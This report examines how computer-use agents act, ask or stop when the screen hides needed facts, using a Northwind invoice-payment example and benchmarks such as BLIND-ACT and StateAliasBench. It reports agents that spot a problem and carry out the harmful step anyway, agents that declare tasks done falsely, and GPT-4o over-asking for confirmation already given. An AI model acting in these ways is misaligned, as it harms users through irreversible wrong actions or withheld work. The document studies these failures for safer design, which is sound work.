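# When a computer-use agent should act, ask or stop because the screen hides what it needs

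## What the agent sees and what the screen leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser, a desktop or a phone by reading its interface and clicking, typing or scrolling. Many research papers call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface it works through. Developers build these agents because much software can be operated only through that interface. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples older business systems in finance and health care, industrial control systems, and closed-source programs that have no programming interface.

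A computer-use agent has to work from what the interface displays, and interfaces leave things out. A page may not show whether a payment has already gone through, what the rest of a list contains, or which of two invoices the user had in mind. When the right action depends on a missing fact, the agent can act anyway, ask the user, or stop. To choose well, the agent needs some idea of what is missing and where it might be found.

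### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who want Claude models to control a desktop, describes the usual cycle of a computer-use agent. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates or a string of text to type. The program carries these out on the machine and returns the results. The model reads the results and chooses again, until it answers in plain text without calling a tool. OpenAI's guide to computer use describes the same cycle for its own models.

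The agent does not watch the screen while this happens. Of the 17 tools in Anthropic's set, only the screenshot and the zoom must return an image. For a click or a keystroke, the program may return just "OK", which confirms that it delivered the input but doesn't show what the input did. The model can also send several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The click and the typing happen before the model receives a new image. If one action fails, the program skips the rest of the batch, but clicking the wrong button doesn't count as a failure. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking. It also advises any program that asks a human to confirm consequential actions to do so before each action, because a single batch can complete a multistep operation.

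### What an observation contains

An observation is whatever the agent receives at one step, most often a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main setting because every platform can supply them. A screenshot preserves layout, colour and images. However, it can show the word "Send" without indicating whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke (*Tactile*, 2026). Programs also tend to shrink screenshots before sending them to the model, which can make file names, tab titles and status-bar text illegible.

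The main alternative to screenshots is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers and similar aids. On the web, an agent may also read the document object model (DOM), the structure from which the browser draws the page. According to *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), such sources can give an agent each control's type, label, position and size. With a tree, the agent can refer to a button by name instead of guessing its coordinates.

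Trees also have gaps. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation describes a tool that, by default, reads only the visible elements of a web page and stops its output at 50,000 characters. A wider setting adds elements outside the visible area, but the tree often still has no useful entry for canvas drawings, embedded video, frames from another site, or very long lists that the page builds piecemeal. *Tactile* adds that real applications frequently expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading.

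Some agents also receive text from outside the interface. In *HybridCUA* (2026), each observation pairs the current screenshot with the output of the previous shell command, including error messages. Additional channels give the agent more information, but much of what determines the result of a click is in files, servers and program memory, and the agent doesn't see it through any of these channels unless it requests it.

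### State, observation and history

The standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Most papers on computer-use agents now start from the POMDP.

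The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For a computer, *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) treats the state as the machine's full configuration, including the operating system, the internals of each application and the contents of the file system. Hu and colleagues add network state and databases. An *action* changes the state according to a transition rule, which may involve chance because networks lag and pages load in an unpredictable order. The agent sees the state only through an *observation*, which depends on the state and reveals just part of it. A *reward* records how well things went, typically 1 if the task ends in success and 0 otherwise.

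Since one observation is not enough, the agent should choose on the basis of its *history*, the whole sequence of what it has observed and done so far:

Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ the action the agent then takes. Equivalently, the agent can summarize the history as a *belief*, a probability for each state the machine might be in, and use that to choose its action.

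In this report, *hidden state* means facts about the software or its data that affect what an action will do but don't appear in the current observation. The definition is limited to facts that affect the action because a screenshot omits countless other things, such as the contents of folders unrelated to the task, and an agent that tried to account for all of them would never finish a task.

Hidden state does the most damage when nothing on the screen hints at it. *State aliasing* occurs when two situations look identical on screen but the same action has different results in them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, use the clipboard as one of their cases. In one session the agent copies a line of text and then opens a blank note. In another it copies a different line and opens the same blank note. The two screens match exactly, and so does the next action, "paste",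 yet the note ends up with different text in it. Formally, two histories h and h′ end in the same observation, while for at least one action a

P(oₜ₊₁ | h, a) ≠ P(oₜ₊₁ | h′, a),

that is, the probabilities of what the agent will observe next are not the same.

An agent that looks only at the current screen therefore cannot get both cases right. Suppose the two situations are equally likely, and pasting is right in the first and wrong in the second. If the agent pastes with probability p whenever it sees this screen, its chance of choosing correctly is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for every value of p. A larger model or more training data would not change this. Liu and colleagues argue similarly, about models that predict the next screen from the current one, that no amount of capacity can recover a distinction absent from the input. The same problem arises when screens are nearly identical.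 Solodko and Wagle (2026) observe in *ScreenSearch* that such desktop screens can hide different stages of a workflow, so that the same interaction has different results.

### What the screen hides, and how to get it back

Sorting missing facts by how an agent could recover them helps it decide what to do next.

Facts that lie off-screen or behind a menu are the easiest to recover, because the agent can reveal them by scrolling or opening the right panel. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) describes how a phone's small screen leaves many elements reachable only by swiping, so the agent has to decide at each step whether to pick something visible or explore further. In an example web page from OpenAI's guide, a fictional parcel service announces that an order is ready, but the locker number and pickup code appear only after a click on "Show pickup details".

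Other facts are only partly visible, as when a column is too narrow for a long name or a dialog box covers the total. The remedy depends on why the text is unreadable. If shrinking the screenshot blurred it, the agent can use Anthropic's zoom tool to capture the region again at full resolution. Zooming doesn't help when the application itself cut the name to its first few letters and an ellipsis. The agent must then widen the column, hover over the name or open the item. To read text under a dialog box, it must close or move the box.

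A third group is facts that have changed since the last screenshot. Models take time to answer, and *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. It calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid when it takes effect. The agent can also make the opposite error, a premature observation, by taking a screenshot before the page has finished responding to the last click. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides timing failures more finely, by where in the loop they occur. The evidence can vanish before any screenshot captures it; the agent can fail to use a newer observation; the screen can change after the decision is final but before the application receives the click; or the click can arrive too late. The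 paper's test cases include a login code that expires while the agent is still choosing and a button that moves.

A fresh screenshot fixes some of this, but it can't show a change that happens after the decision is final. The program that carries out the click has to check for that. Immediately before clicking, OpenAI's sample code verifies that the permitted control is still under the pointer, with a comment that the page may have changed after approval.

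Earlier steps can also leave behind information that the current screen may not show. Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds: files that someone has copied, moved or deleted; the clipboard; the order of a collection, such as a playback queue; and timers that are still running. If an agent copies a sentence and then edits the original, a paste still produces the old wording. The agent may find what it needs in its history. If not, it can often check by opening the destination folder or the queue. But the history covers only the current session, so it doesn't show what the user copied before the agent started.

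All of the facts so far are *world-side information*, which can be found in the software or in the record of what the agent did with it. *User-side information* consists of wishes and permissions that only the user can supply, such as whether they would accept a later delivery date or are happy for the agent to spend money. Old orders and saved settings can sometimes indicate what the user wanted in the past, but they don't give the agent permission to make a purchase today.

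Finally, some facts are available to neither the agent nor the user, such as whether a server will time out halfway through a request, or whether a colleague in another office paid a bill yesterday by a bank transfer that has not yet reached the accounts. The colleague knows about the payment, but asking the user would only produce another guess.

### An invoice to pay

The rest of this report uses one example. A user tells the agent, "Pay the March invoice from Northwind with the company card." The agent opens the accounts page and takes a screenshot. The screenshot shows one unpaid invoice from Northwind, dated 3 March and due on 2 April. A second, dated 24 February and due on 26 March, is further down the page than the screenshot reaches. The payment form offers one saved card, but its name is cut off after a few letters, so it could be the company's card or the user's own. Next to it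 is a Pay button, and payments cannot be undone.

The task seems easy from the screenshot alone, which shows one Northwind invoice with a March date. Scrolling would reveal a second invoice, and the card's details page would probably show its full name. Both are world-side information, while what the user meant by "March" is user-side. People use "March" for either the month the supplier issued the invoice or the month payment is due, and here the two readings pick out different invoices. An agent that never scrolls has no reason to notice this ambiguity, so it would pay the first invoice, which might be the right one.

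The example can also produce state aliasing. Suppose the agent clicks Pay and the page reloads with the form as it was before the click. The form looks the same whether the payment went through and the list hasn't updated yet, or the click never registered. A second click would pay twice in the first case but is needed in the second.

### Acting, looking, asking and stopping

At each step the agent has four options. To *act* is to take the next step that the task calls for. Many such steps are harmless, like clicking into a text field, and the agent can take them on little evidence and correct itself afterwards. Paying, sending, deleting and submitting are *commit actions*, which need care because they change something outside the agent's own scratch space. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* suggests having a human confirm decisions with meaningful consequences, such as financial transactions.

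To *look* is to gather information from the software without changing anything that matters. Whether an action counts as looking depends on its effect, not its type. Taking a screenshot is always a look, but a left click may open a details page or submit an order, so the agent has to work out which before it clicks.

To *ask* is to question the user, either for information ("Which of these two invoices?") or for permission ("Shall I pay this one now?"). To *stop* is to withhold the action, say why, and hand the task back. Some benchmarks already include a narrower form of stopping. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), an agent can end a run by declaring success or failure, and it earns credit for correctly declaring a task infeasible. Here, stopping also includes tasks that could be done but that the agent lacks sufficient grounds for doing.

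An agent can choose sensibly between acting, asking and stopping only if it can also look for more information. Otherwise it would have to guess, interrupt the user or abandon the task whenever the screen left something out, which happens at nearly every step. Guessing every time would sooner or later lead it to pay the wrong invoice, and asking every time would make it slower than doing the job by hand. A textbook puzzle about partial observability illustrates the problem. A player faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, at even odds. If the player can only open a door or walk away, they can only weigh the stakes. If they can listen at the doors first, they must also decide whether listening is worth the penalty it carries and the risk of mishearing.

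Like the player who can listen, a computer-use agent can usually get more information. Liu and colleagues contrast it with a model that only predicts the next screen and has to work with the information it is given, whereas an agent can interact further to get what it lacks. With the Northwind invoice, scrolling and opening the card's details page may take a few seconds and leave one question for the user, which the agent can now ask precisely, giving both invoices and their dates. If the second invoice had been dated April and due in May, only the first would have had an invoice date or due date in March, and after scrolling, the agent would have had little reason to ask about the month.

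## Noticing that something needed is missing

The agent will scroll down to the second Northwind invoice only if it recognizes that the screenshot may leave something out. Agents often carry on without recognizing this. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks in which simply doing what the user asked would go wrong. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the newest models it tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old.

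The benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 30 tasks for each of three patterns. In the first, the context makes a harmless request harmful. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a threat. In the second, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. The third, ambiguity, is the closest to the invoice example. In one task, the user says there should be a script in the current directory that organises files and asks the agent to run it, but the directory holds two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening either, and the script deleted every file.

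On average, the agents set out to do the wrong thing in 80.8% of tasks and carried it through in 41.3%. For the ambiguous tasks alone, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. Some of the gap is due to lack of ability. Llama-3.2-11B set out to do the wrong thing in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. These rates don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. Going ahead is also wrong in every task, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

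Warning the agents helped somewhat. An instruction to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average rate of bad intentions to 65.2%, and a further instruction to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved the most, from 63.3% to 21.1%.

Some agents noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. In a task about protecting confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the permission setting the user had asked for was insecure, named a safer one, and then typed the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 observed that the swap partition would not fit on the disk but tried to create it because the user had requested it. The benchmark AgentAbstain likewise found that most failures during a run came after the agent had seen the warning sign. Noticing a gap therefore helps little unless the agent also holds off on its next action.

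### Listing what the next action needs

An agent can find a gap by listing the action's *preconditions*, meaning whatever must be true, known or authorised before the action is justified, and checking them one by one. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) builds its Informed Abstention Framework on this idea. The list comes from the operation and doesn't depend on how sure the model is. If a payroll tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason, the agent can't make a valid call until it has all three.

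The framework distinguishes three kinds of gap, each with its own response:

- A *specification gap* is a missing input. A manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", and the staff database contains two Sarahs. The agent should ask for exactly the missing item and say what it will do once it has the answer.
- A *verification gap* is a fact about the software that the agent relies on but has not confirmed, such as whether a server it has just restarted is running again. The agent should make one limited check, then either continue or hand the matter to a person.
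- An *authority gap* arises when an action would commit the user to something that they have not specifically approved. The agent should prepare everything, state what it is about to do, and wait for a yes.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have the organisation deploying the agent decide in advance which tools need approval. They do not leave this to the model, because it can misjudge what is sensitive, and an attacker can trick it into treating a risky step as routine.

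The checks run outside the model, in a wrapper around its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper looks for missing fields. It then queries the system's state up to five times, at half-second intervals. Finally, it has a separate model check whether the user has authorised the action. That model is given the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for one malicious input to fool both models. If a check fails, the wrapper blocks the call and records the unmet condition, so the agent can't notice a problem and carry on anyway.

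The test used 144 simulated requests about staff records and servers. The agent should have held back in 120 of them and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had already supplied whatever was missing. Seven models handled the requests under three conditions, and the table gives the lowest and highest results among the models.

| Condition | Hazardous requests blocked | Authorised requests completed |
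|---|---|---|
| No policy on holding back | 50.8–80.0% | 25.0–91.7% |
| Written instructions only | 63.3–83.3% | 4.2–83.3% |
| Wrapper | 87.5–90.8% | 75.0–91.7% |

Written instructions had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o's completion rate for authorised requests fell from 79.2% to 4.2% because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models improved on both measures. With the wrapper, every model blocked more hazardous requests than under either other condition. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining shortfall to cases where the agent declined in text without calling a tool, which left the wrapper nothing to intercept.

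The results also give limited evidence on models newer than those in BLIND-ACT. Without the wrapper, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked only 61.7% of the hazardous requests and completed only 29.2% of the authorised ones. It was too bold on some requests and too cautious on others, which suggests that making a model more cautious overall would not make it better at noticing what is missing.

The wrapper's advantage may be smaller than it appears. The baseline prompt told agents to "Proceed with requests efficiently" and not to delay, which encouraged the behaviour being tested. With only 24 authorised requests, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. A wrapper can only block calls, so it can't by itself have raised Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate on authorised requests from 29.2% to 79.2%. The different instructions in each condition are the likelier cause.

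### A checklist for the Northwind payment

The tools in that test had named fields, such as an employee number. A computer-use agent often has only a click, whose only required fields are its coordinates. A wrapper that checked only the call would therefore find nothing missing when the agent clicked Pay. The agent or its wrapper first has to work out what operation the click would trigger, and then what that operation needs.

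| The payment needs | The first screenshot shows | Gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one invoice the user means | One Northwind invoice with a March date, in a list that continues off-screen | Verification, then specification | Scroll, and if two invoices fit, ask which |
| The company card | A saved card with its name cut off | Verification | Open the card's details page |
| Approval of this payment | Nothing beyond the original instruction | Authority | State the supplier, invoice, amount and card, and wait for a yes |
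| Confirmation that the payment went through | Nothing until after the click | Verification | Check the payment history before clicking again |

Each checklist item should name the evidence that would settle it, because a badly worded item can hide a gap. If the first item read "invoice identified", an agent looking at the first screenshot would tick it and move on. If it read "I have seen the whole list and only one invoice fits", the agent would have to scroll, and only then could it discover the specification gap.

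Whether the payment needs separate approval is debatable, since the user did say to pay. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian apply a strict standard in their test, where a request to pay a named employee a $5,000 bonus still counts as lacking explicit authorisation. But an organisation could reasonably decide that the original instruction is enough for small bills from known suppliers, once the agent knows which bill the user meant.

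Someone also has to write the lists. A small team can write them for a fixed set of payroll or server tools, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect the work to become a governance problem of its own when there are hundreds of tools. A computer-use agent may open websites that its developers have never seen. A model can draft a list on the spot, but it may leave out the item that matters.

### Reading the agent's own uncertainty

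The other way to detect a gap is to measure how unsure the agent is, which requires no list. *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes *perceptual uncertainty*, when a crowded screen makes it hard to find the right element, from *decision uncertainty*, when the task is unclear. If a user asks for a coffee and the app offers several levels of sweetness, the agent may see every option clearly and still not know which to choose. Other researchers divide uncertainty by whether the information that could resolve it would come from the user or from the world.

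Their agent, RecAgent, reduces perceptual uncertainty by keeping only the screen elements that seem relevant to the current step. To reduce decision uncertainty, a model decides after each successful action whether to ask the user a question. RecAgent completed 47.8% of the phone tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, compared with 40.5% for the agent it extends. These runs did not include questions to the user, which the paper only illustrates with the coffee order, so the gain comes from filtering the screen and retrying failed steps. Filtering can also remove elements the agent needs. On screens with hundreds of elements, selecting by keyword alone cut the success rate from 64.5% to 53.2%.

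More precise measures exist for a narrower problem called *grounding*, which means turning an instruction such as "click Pay" into a position on the screen. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, have a model choose the position ten times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers scatter. They group the clicks into regions and give each region a share p of the total, from the largest, p₁, downwards. With M regions, where M is at least 2, their uncertainty score is approximately

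U = 0.6(1 − Σpᵢ²) + 0.2(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln M + 0.2(p₂/p₁).

The first two terms grow as the clicks spread over more regions, and the last grows as the shares of the top two regions get closer. U is 0.7 when two buttons get equal shares of the clicks, and about 0.22 when the shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

A score needs a threshold above which the agent should hold back, and SafeGround sets one with a statistical guarantee. The researchers first run the model on examples for which they know the right answer. Suppose that n clicks score at or below some candidate threshold and that X of these are wrong. The observed error rate, X/n, might be low by luck, so SafeGround calculates an upper bound: the highest true error rate R for which

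Pr(Binomial(n, R) ≤ X) ≥ 0.05.

That is, if the true rate were higher than R, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. SafeGround then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the error rate the user will tolerate. With 95% confidence, the share of wrong clicks among those the agent accepts will not exceed that rate, provided new screens resemble the ones used for calibration. Tightening the bound takes a lot of data. A hundred accepted clicks with no errors show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

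Wang and colleagues tested the method on ScreenSpot-Pro, a collection of click targets in professional software, and sent the clicks that exceeded the threshold to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. With Holo1.5-7B as the first model, the combination hit the right target 58.66% of the time, compared with 53.28% for Gemini alone. The tolerated error rate in that run was 0.34, the lowest in their results table, and one of the six models could not meet any level below 0.46. Even with a real guarantee, a system that may be wrong on a third of the clicks it accepts should not be used for tasks like paying invoices.

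Sampling ten clicks is also slow. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, get a confidence score from the single click that the model was going to make anyway. Many models write a position as digits, and for each digit they compute a probability for every alternative. The *entropy* H of those probabilities is 0 when the model is certain of the digit and about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. A mistake in the hundreds digit moves the click by at least 100 units on the coordinate scale and probably onto another control, whereas a mistake in the units digit may leave it on the same button. The method, called PACE, therefore weights each digit by its place value. For one three-digit coordinate, the confidence is

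−(100 H_hundreds + 10 H_tens + H_units) / 111.

In one pair of examples, a correct click had an entropy of 0.19 in the hundreds digit of its coordinate and 2.29 in the units digit, while a wrong click had 2.06 and 0.27. A plain average of the entropies makes the correct click seem less certain than the wrong one, whereas PACE rates it as more certain. When asked directly, the model gave both clicks a 0.98 probability of being right.

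PACE scored a randomly chosen correct click above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% to 90% of the time for the three agents in the main comparison. SafeGround's combined score did so 68% to 80% of the time on the same clicks, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. When an agent called EvoCUA-8B skipped the 30% of clicks with the lowest PACE scores, it avoided 56.1% of its wrong clicks. Of the half with the highest scores, 81.0% were correct. PACE only ranks clicks, so a developer who wants the probability that a particular click is wrong has to calibrate the scores separately.

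### Why a confident click can still be wrong

In both studies, a click counts as correct if it lands inside the box around the target. This scoring doesn't measure whether the agent should have clicked the target at all.

In cases of state aliasing, such as when the Northwind form reloads unchanged after a click on Pay, the grounding model's confidence score is the same whether a second click is needed or would pay twice. This is because the model receives only the screenshot and an instruction such as "click Pay", which are identical in both cases. The score will probably be high because the button is clearly visible, and taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not change that.

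Missing information can make the agent look more confident. When only one of the two Northwind invoices is on the screen, all ten sampled clicks are likely to land on it. After the agent scrolls and both are in view, the samples may split between them and the uncertainty score may rise. That would be too late to prompt the agent to scroll.

Click confidence is still useful for catching a click that is about to land on Cancel instead of Pay, or for showing that the agent is unsure which of two similar visible buttons to choose. Before paying, the agent needs a list of preconditions as well as this score, so that it can judge whether to pay at all.

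### When the agent's evidence disagrees with the screen

Even a good checklist fails if the agent checks off items based on bad evidence. Some agents receive both a screenshot and the page structure, which can disagree if, for example, the page changes between the two captures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 735 test cases to find out whether models follow the screenshot or the page structure when the two conflict (*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*).

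In one test case, a highlighted control reads "Reservations" in the screenshot, but the matching text in the page structure has been changed to "Budget Truck". Given only the screenshots, the seven models read 85% to 93% of such items correctly. When they also received the page structure, they often repeated its false text. Of the items each model had read correctly from the screenshot alone, the share it then got wrong by following the page structure ranged from 30% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 75% (InternVL3-8B), with GPT-5.4 at 51%. Two people who received the same screenshots and page structures followed the false text 3% of the time.

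The problem also arises on live websites that nobody has altered. The researchers collected 42 usable cases in which a clock, price ticker or counter changed between the capture of the page structure and the screenshot. Four open models reported the outdated value in 38% to 88% of them. Labels that only reworded the visible text misled the models at most 8% of the time. So the dangerous input is a plausible old value for the field the agent needs. On the accounts page, a structure captured a moment too early could still list a paid invoice as unpaid.

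A single error of this kind can make a whole task fail. In one experiment with short web tasks, the researchers falsified the structure only at the first step and kept all later observations accurate. On tasks that needed at least two steps, an agent that followed the false text at the start recovered at most 3% of the time.

Unlike most hidden state, a conflict between two sources is visible to the agent, and a program can check for it before each click, but deciding what to do next is harder. Telling GPT-5.4 to trust the screenshot cut its rate of switching from 51% to 5% when it only had to report what was on the screen. A similar instruction did little for open models that had to pick an element from a numbered list taken from the structure: 92% to 97% of their choices still followed the false text. Zhang and colleagues also tried cropping the screenshot around the chosen element and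 blocking the action if the crop did not show the intended target. That prevented many wrong clicks, but it blocked 59% to 77% of the actions in conflict and left the tasks unfinished. The best results came from searching the screen for a matching element when the check failed. This lowered the error rate by 24 to 44 percentage points and required about two extra model queries per action.

The study defines the screenshot as correct. In practice, the screenshot may be older than the source it conflicts with, so it is safer to capture both again before choosing between them.

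Bad evidence can also come from the tools that connect the model to the machine. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source applications. In 88 of these failures, the agent relied on evidence that did not match the live interface. One agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen where its own tool had detected only 66 elements. Another typed a WhatsApp message and clicked Send, but the click landed on the agent's own transparent status window, which covered the button. A third concluded that a table had no "topics" column and gave up, although scrolling sideways would have revealed it.

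Many of these failures are easy to miss because the software does the wrong thing without crashing or reporting an error, as happened in 119 of the 335. The researchers confirmed 99 defects from user reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and counted each one they could reproduce, so the proportions describe this collection and not how often agents fail in use.

Ordinary code could catch several of these cases without the model's judgement by checking that element 70 exists, that the intended window is on top, and whether a table extends beyond what is visible. A third of the applications let agents act without confirming basic preconditions, such as that a terminal is open before typing a command into it. Shao and colleagues wrote MalvaGuard, a program that scans an agent's source code for missing checks before release. On 20 further applications, it found 86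 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. It did less well on missing preconditions because those checks are often spread over several components.

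## When remembered or inferred state can be trusted

Suppose the agent opens the details page of the saved card, reads that the card belongs to the company, and returns to the payment form. The form still cuts off the name after a few letters, so the agent has to rely on its memory. It may also assume that the 3 March invoice is still unpaid because it was unpaid a few minutes ago. That assumption is an example of *inferred state*, which is hidden state that an agent assumes from memory, convention or guesswork without checking it.

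An agent has to infer some of what it needs to know, because checking every fact before every click would take longer than the task. The risk depends on how often the agent is wrong about the hidden state and whether it can repair the damage.

### Identical screens with different histories

Liu and colleagues used StateAliasBench, a set of 800 pairs of histories from real Android apps, to measure how well *GUI world models* can work out hidden state. These models predict the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action. An agent can use them to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

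Each pair is a case of state aliasing, in which the screen and the next action are the same but the results differ. In one pair, the agent confirms moving a file in one history and cancels the move in the other. In both, the agent then returns to a search box for the destination folder, and its next action is to type the file's name. The search finds the file only if the move went ahead.

The pairs divide equally among files, the clipboard, ordered lists and timers. To check that nothing gave the answer away, the researchers compared the complete input each world model would receive from the two histories, and it was identical in all 800 pairs. They also replayed 25 pairs, running each history three times, and got the expected result in all 150 runs.

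A model gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both results correctly. The table shows the scores for Code2World-8B, which writes its predicted screen as a web page.

| What Code2World receives | Single histories correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action only | 8.6% | 0% |
| Raw history as well | 24.1% | 15.6% |
| State worked out from the best prompted memory | 54.7% | 35.4% |
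| State worked out by a trained estimator | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| True state | 90.9% | 86.5% |

A model given only the screen and the action, and run without randomness, must score zero on pairs because it lacks the information that distinguishes the two cases. The two inputs in a pair are identical, so the model makes the same prediction for both and gets at most one right. Randomness would not help much, since a model that predicted one result with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p would get both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼.

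Scoring each history separately would have hidden this problem. Given only the screen, Code2World got no pairs right on the file tasks, but it got 34% of single histories right because a file is either there or not, so a guess is often correct.

Supplying the raw history raised the score for pairs to only 15.6%, although the history contained everything needed to work out the answer. The best memory that needed no special training came from Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent that keeps notes on its progress and on content it may need later. A general 8-billion-parameter model wrote the notes and then inferred the hidden state from them.

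The trained estimator is smaller, with 2 billion parameters, but it learned this specific skill from 2,538 examples with known answers. The same model recovered both hidden states in 15.1% of pairs before training and 84.9% afterwards.

A model can be given the true hidden state and still mispredict what an action will do. Code2World failed on 13.5% of pairs when given the true state, and most of those failures involved ordered lists. It got every clipboard pair right but only 61.5% of the list pairs, where it had to reproduce a whole sequence on the predicted screen.

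Some kinds of state were also easier to remember than others. From Mobile-Agent-v2's notes, the general model recovered both states in 65% of clipboard pairs, 21% of list pairs, 14% of file pairs and 8% of timer pairs. The clipboard holds one value, set by the last copy, so the model only has to find that copy. It has to combine the start time with every pause and reset to know how long a timer has left. This suggests that an agent can rely more on a value it has just copied or read than on one it has to work out from many steps.

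### Remembering the event but not the object

An agent can remember everything that happened and still attach it to the wrong object. Liu and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of file histories in which they swapped the roles of two files. In one history the agent might copy the target file and cancel the copying of another file, and the reverse happens in the paired history. Both histories contain one completed and one cancelled copy, so the model has to track which file each belongs to.

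The general model, given the complete history, gave the same answer for both members of 58 pairs and got both answers right in only one pair. None of the three note-keeping systems got more than two pairs right.

Poor note-taking doesn't fully explain these failures. Even when the final notes named both files and recorded what had happened to each, the model got the target file's state wrong in 42 of 51 cases with Mobile-Agent-v2's notes and in 81 of 105 with those of another system, MemGUI-ConAct. In one case, the notes recorded that the agent had cancelled copying the target file and had copied the other one. The target was therefore in the source folder and not in the destination, but the model concluded the opposite about both folders.

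An agent handling two Northwind invoices could make the same mistake. If its notes list "opened invoice, cancelled payment, opened invoice, paid", it has to work out which invoice it paid. A safer record would have one entry per invoice, with the date, the amount, whether it is paid, and when the agent last checked.

There is some evidence that this kind of note helps. Liu and colleagues trained the note-writing part of one memory system to record the current state at each step. The same general model then recovered both states in 40.6% of all pairs, up from 15.6%. On the file pairs alone, the rate rose from 1.5% to 31%.

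### From predicting screens to operating them

These results concern models that predict screens. A low score on StateAliasBench means that an agent would often be wrong if it relied on its notes without looking. An agent that operates the software can also open the folder and look, so it wouldn't necessarily go wrong as often.

The models that read the histories and notes were also small. A frontier model might track the objects much better, but Liu and colleagues did not use one for this.

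In other respects the benchmark was easier than real work. The researchers told each model which kind of state to recover, such as the clipboard's contents or the order of a queue, whereas an agent doing real work first has to realise that the clipboard matters. The history also contained every relevant event, since nobody else was using the phone. On a shared accounts page, a colleague can pay an invoice without the payment appearing in the agent's history, and an agent relying on a perfect memory of that history would wrongly conclude that the invoice was unpaid.

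The trained estimator worked fairly well in unfamiliar conditions, recovering 79.8% of states when the researchers changed the apps and 84.9% when they added distracting events. Accuracy fell only modestly with longer histories, from 89.5% at a depth of 4, the shortest tested, to 84.5% at 32, the longest.

Estimating hidden state has so far raised task completion only slightly. On AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 58.6% with Code2World's predictions and 60.6% when the estimator also gave Code2World its estimate of the hidden state. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 44.8% to 47.4%. Many tasks don't depend on hidden state, and an agent can fail for other reasons.

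One of the rescued tasks shows how the estimator can help. The agent had to delete q2a8_banana.mp3 but deleted q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 instead. Without the estimator, Code2World predicted that a search would not show the requested file, and the agent later declared the task complete. With the estimator, Code2World predicted that the file would appear, and the agent went on to delete it. The benchmark counted the run as a success even though the wrong file stayed deleted.

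### When more screenshots make things worse

Agents also fill gaps from experience of similar screens, for example by assuming a setting is in the same menu as last time. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent can consult screenshots from recorded runs of other tasks. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld's desktop tasks and had another model label each failure with one or more causes.

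Full screenshots raised the success rate slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%, and changed the mix of failures. Misreading the current screen contributed to 69.6% of failures, down from 73.1%. Missing an operation that was hidden until the agent opened something else, such as a menu or sidebar, contributed to 78.8%, up from 67.1%. Misplaced clicks were involved in 36.1%, up from 27.5%.

In one task, the agent had to add a transition to a slide, and the settings were behind a small sidebar icon. A remembered screenshot led the agent to look for the right icon, but the agent clicked in the wrong place. A full screenshot contains many details irrelevant to the current step, and the relevant icon may be tiny.

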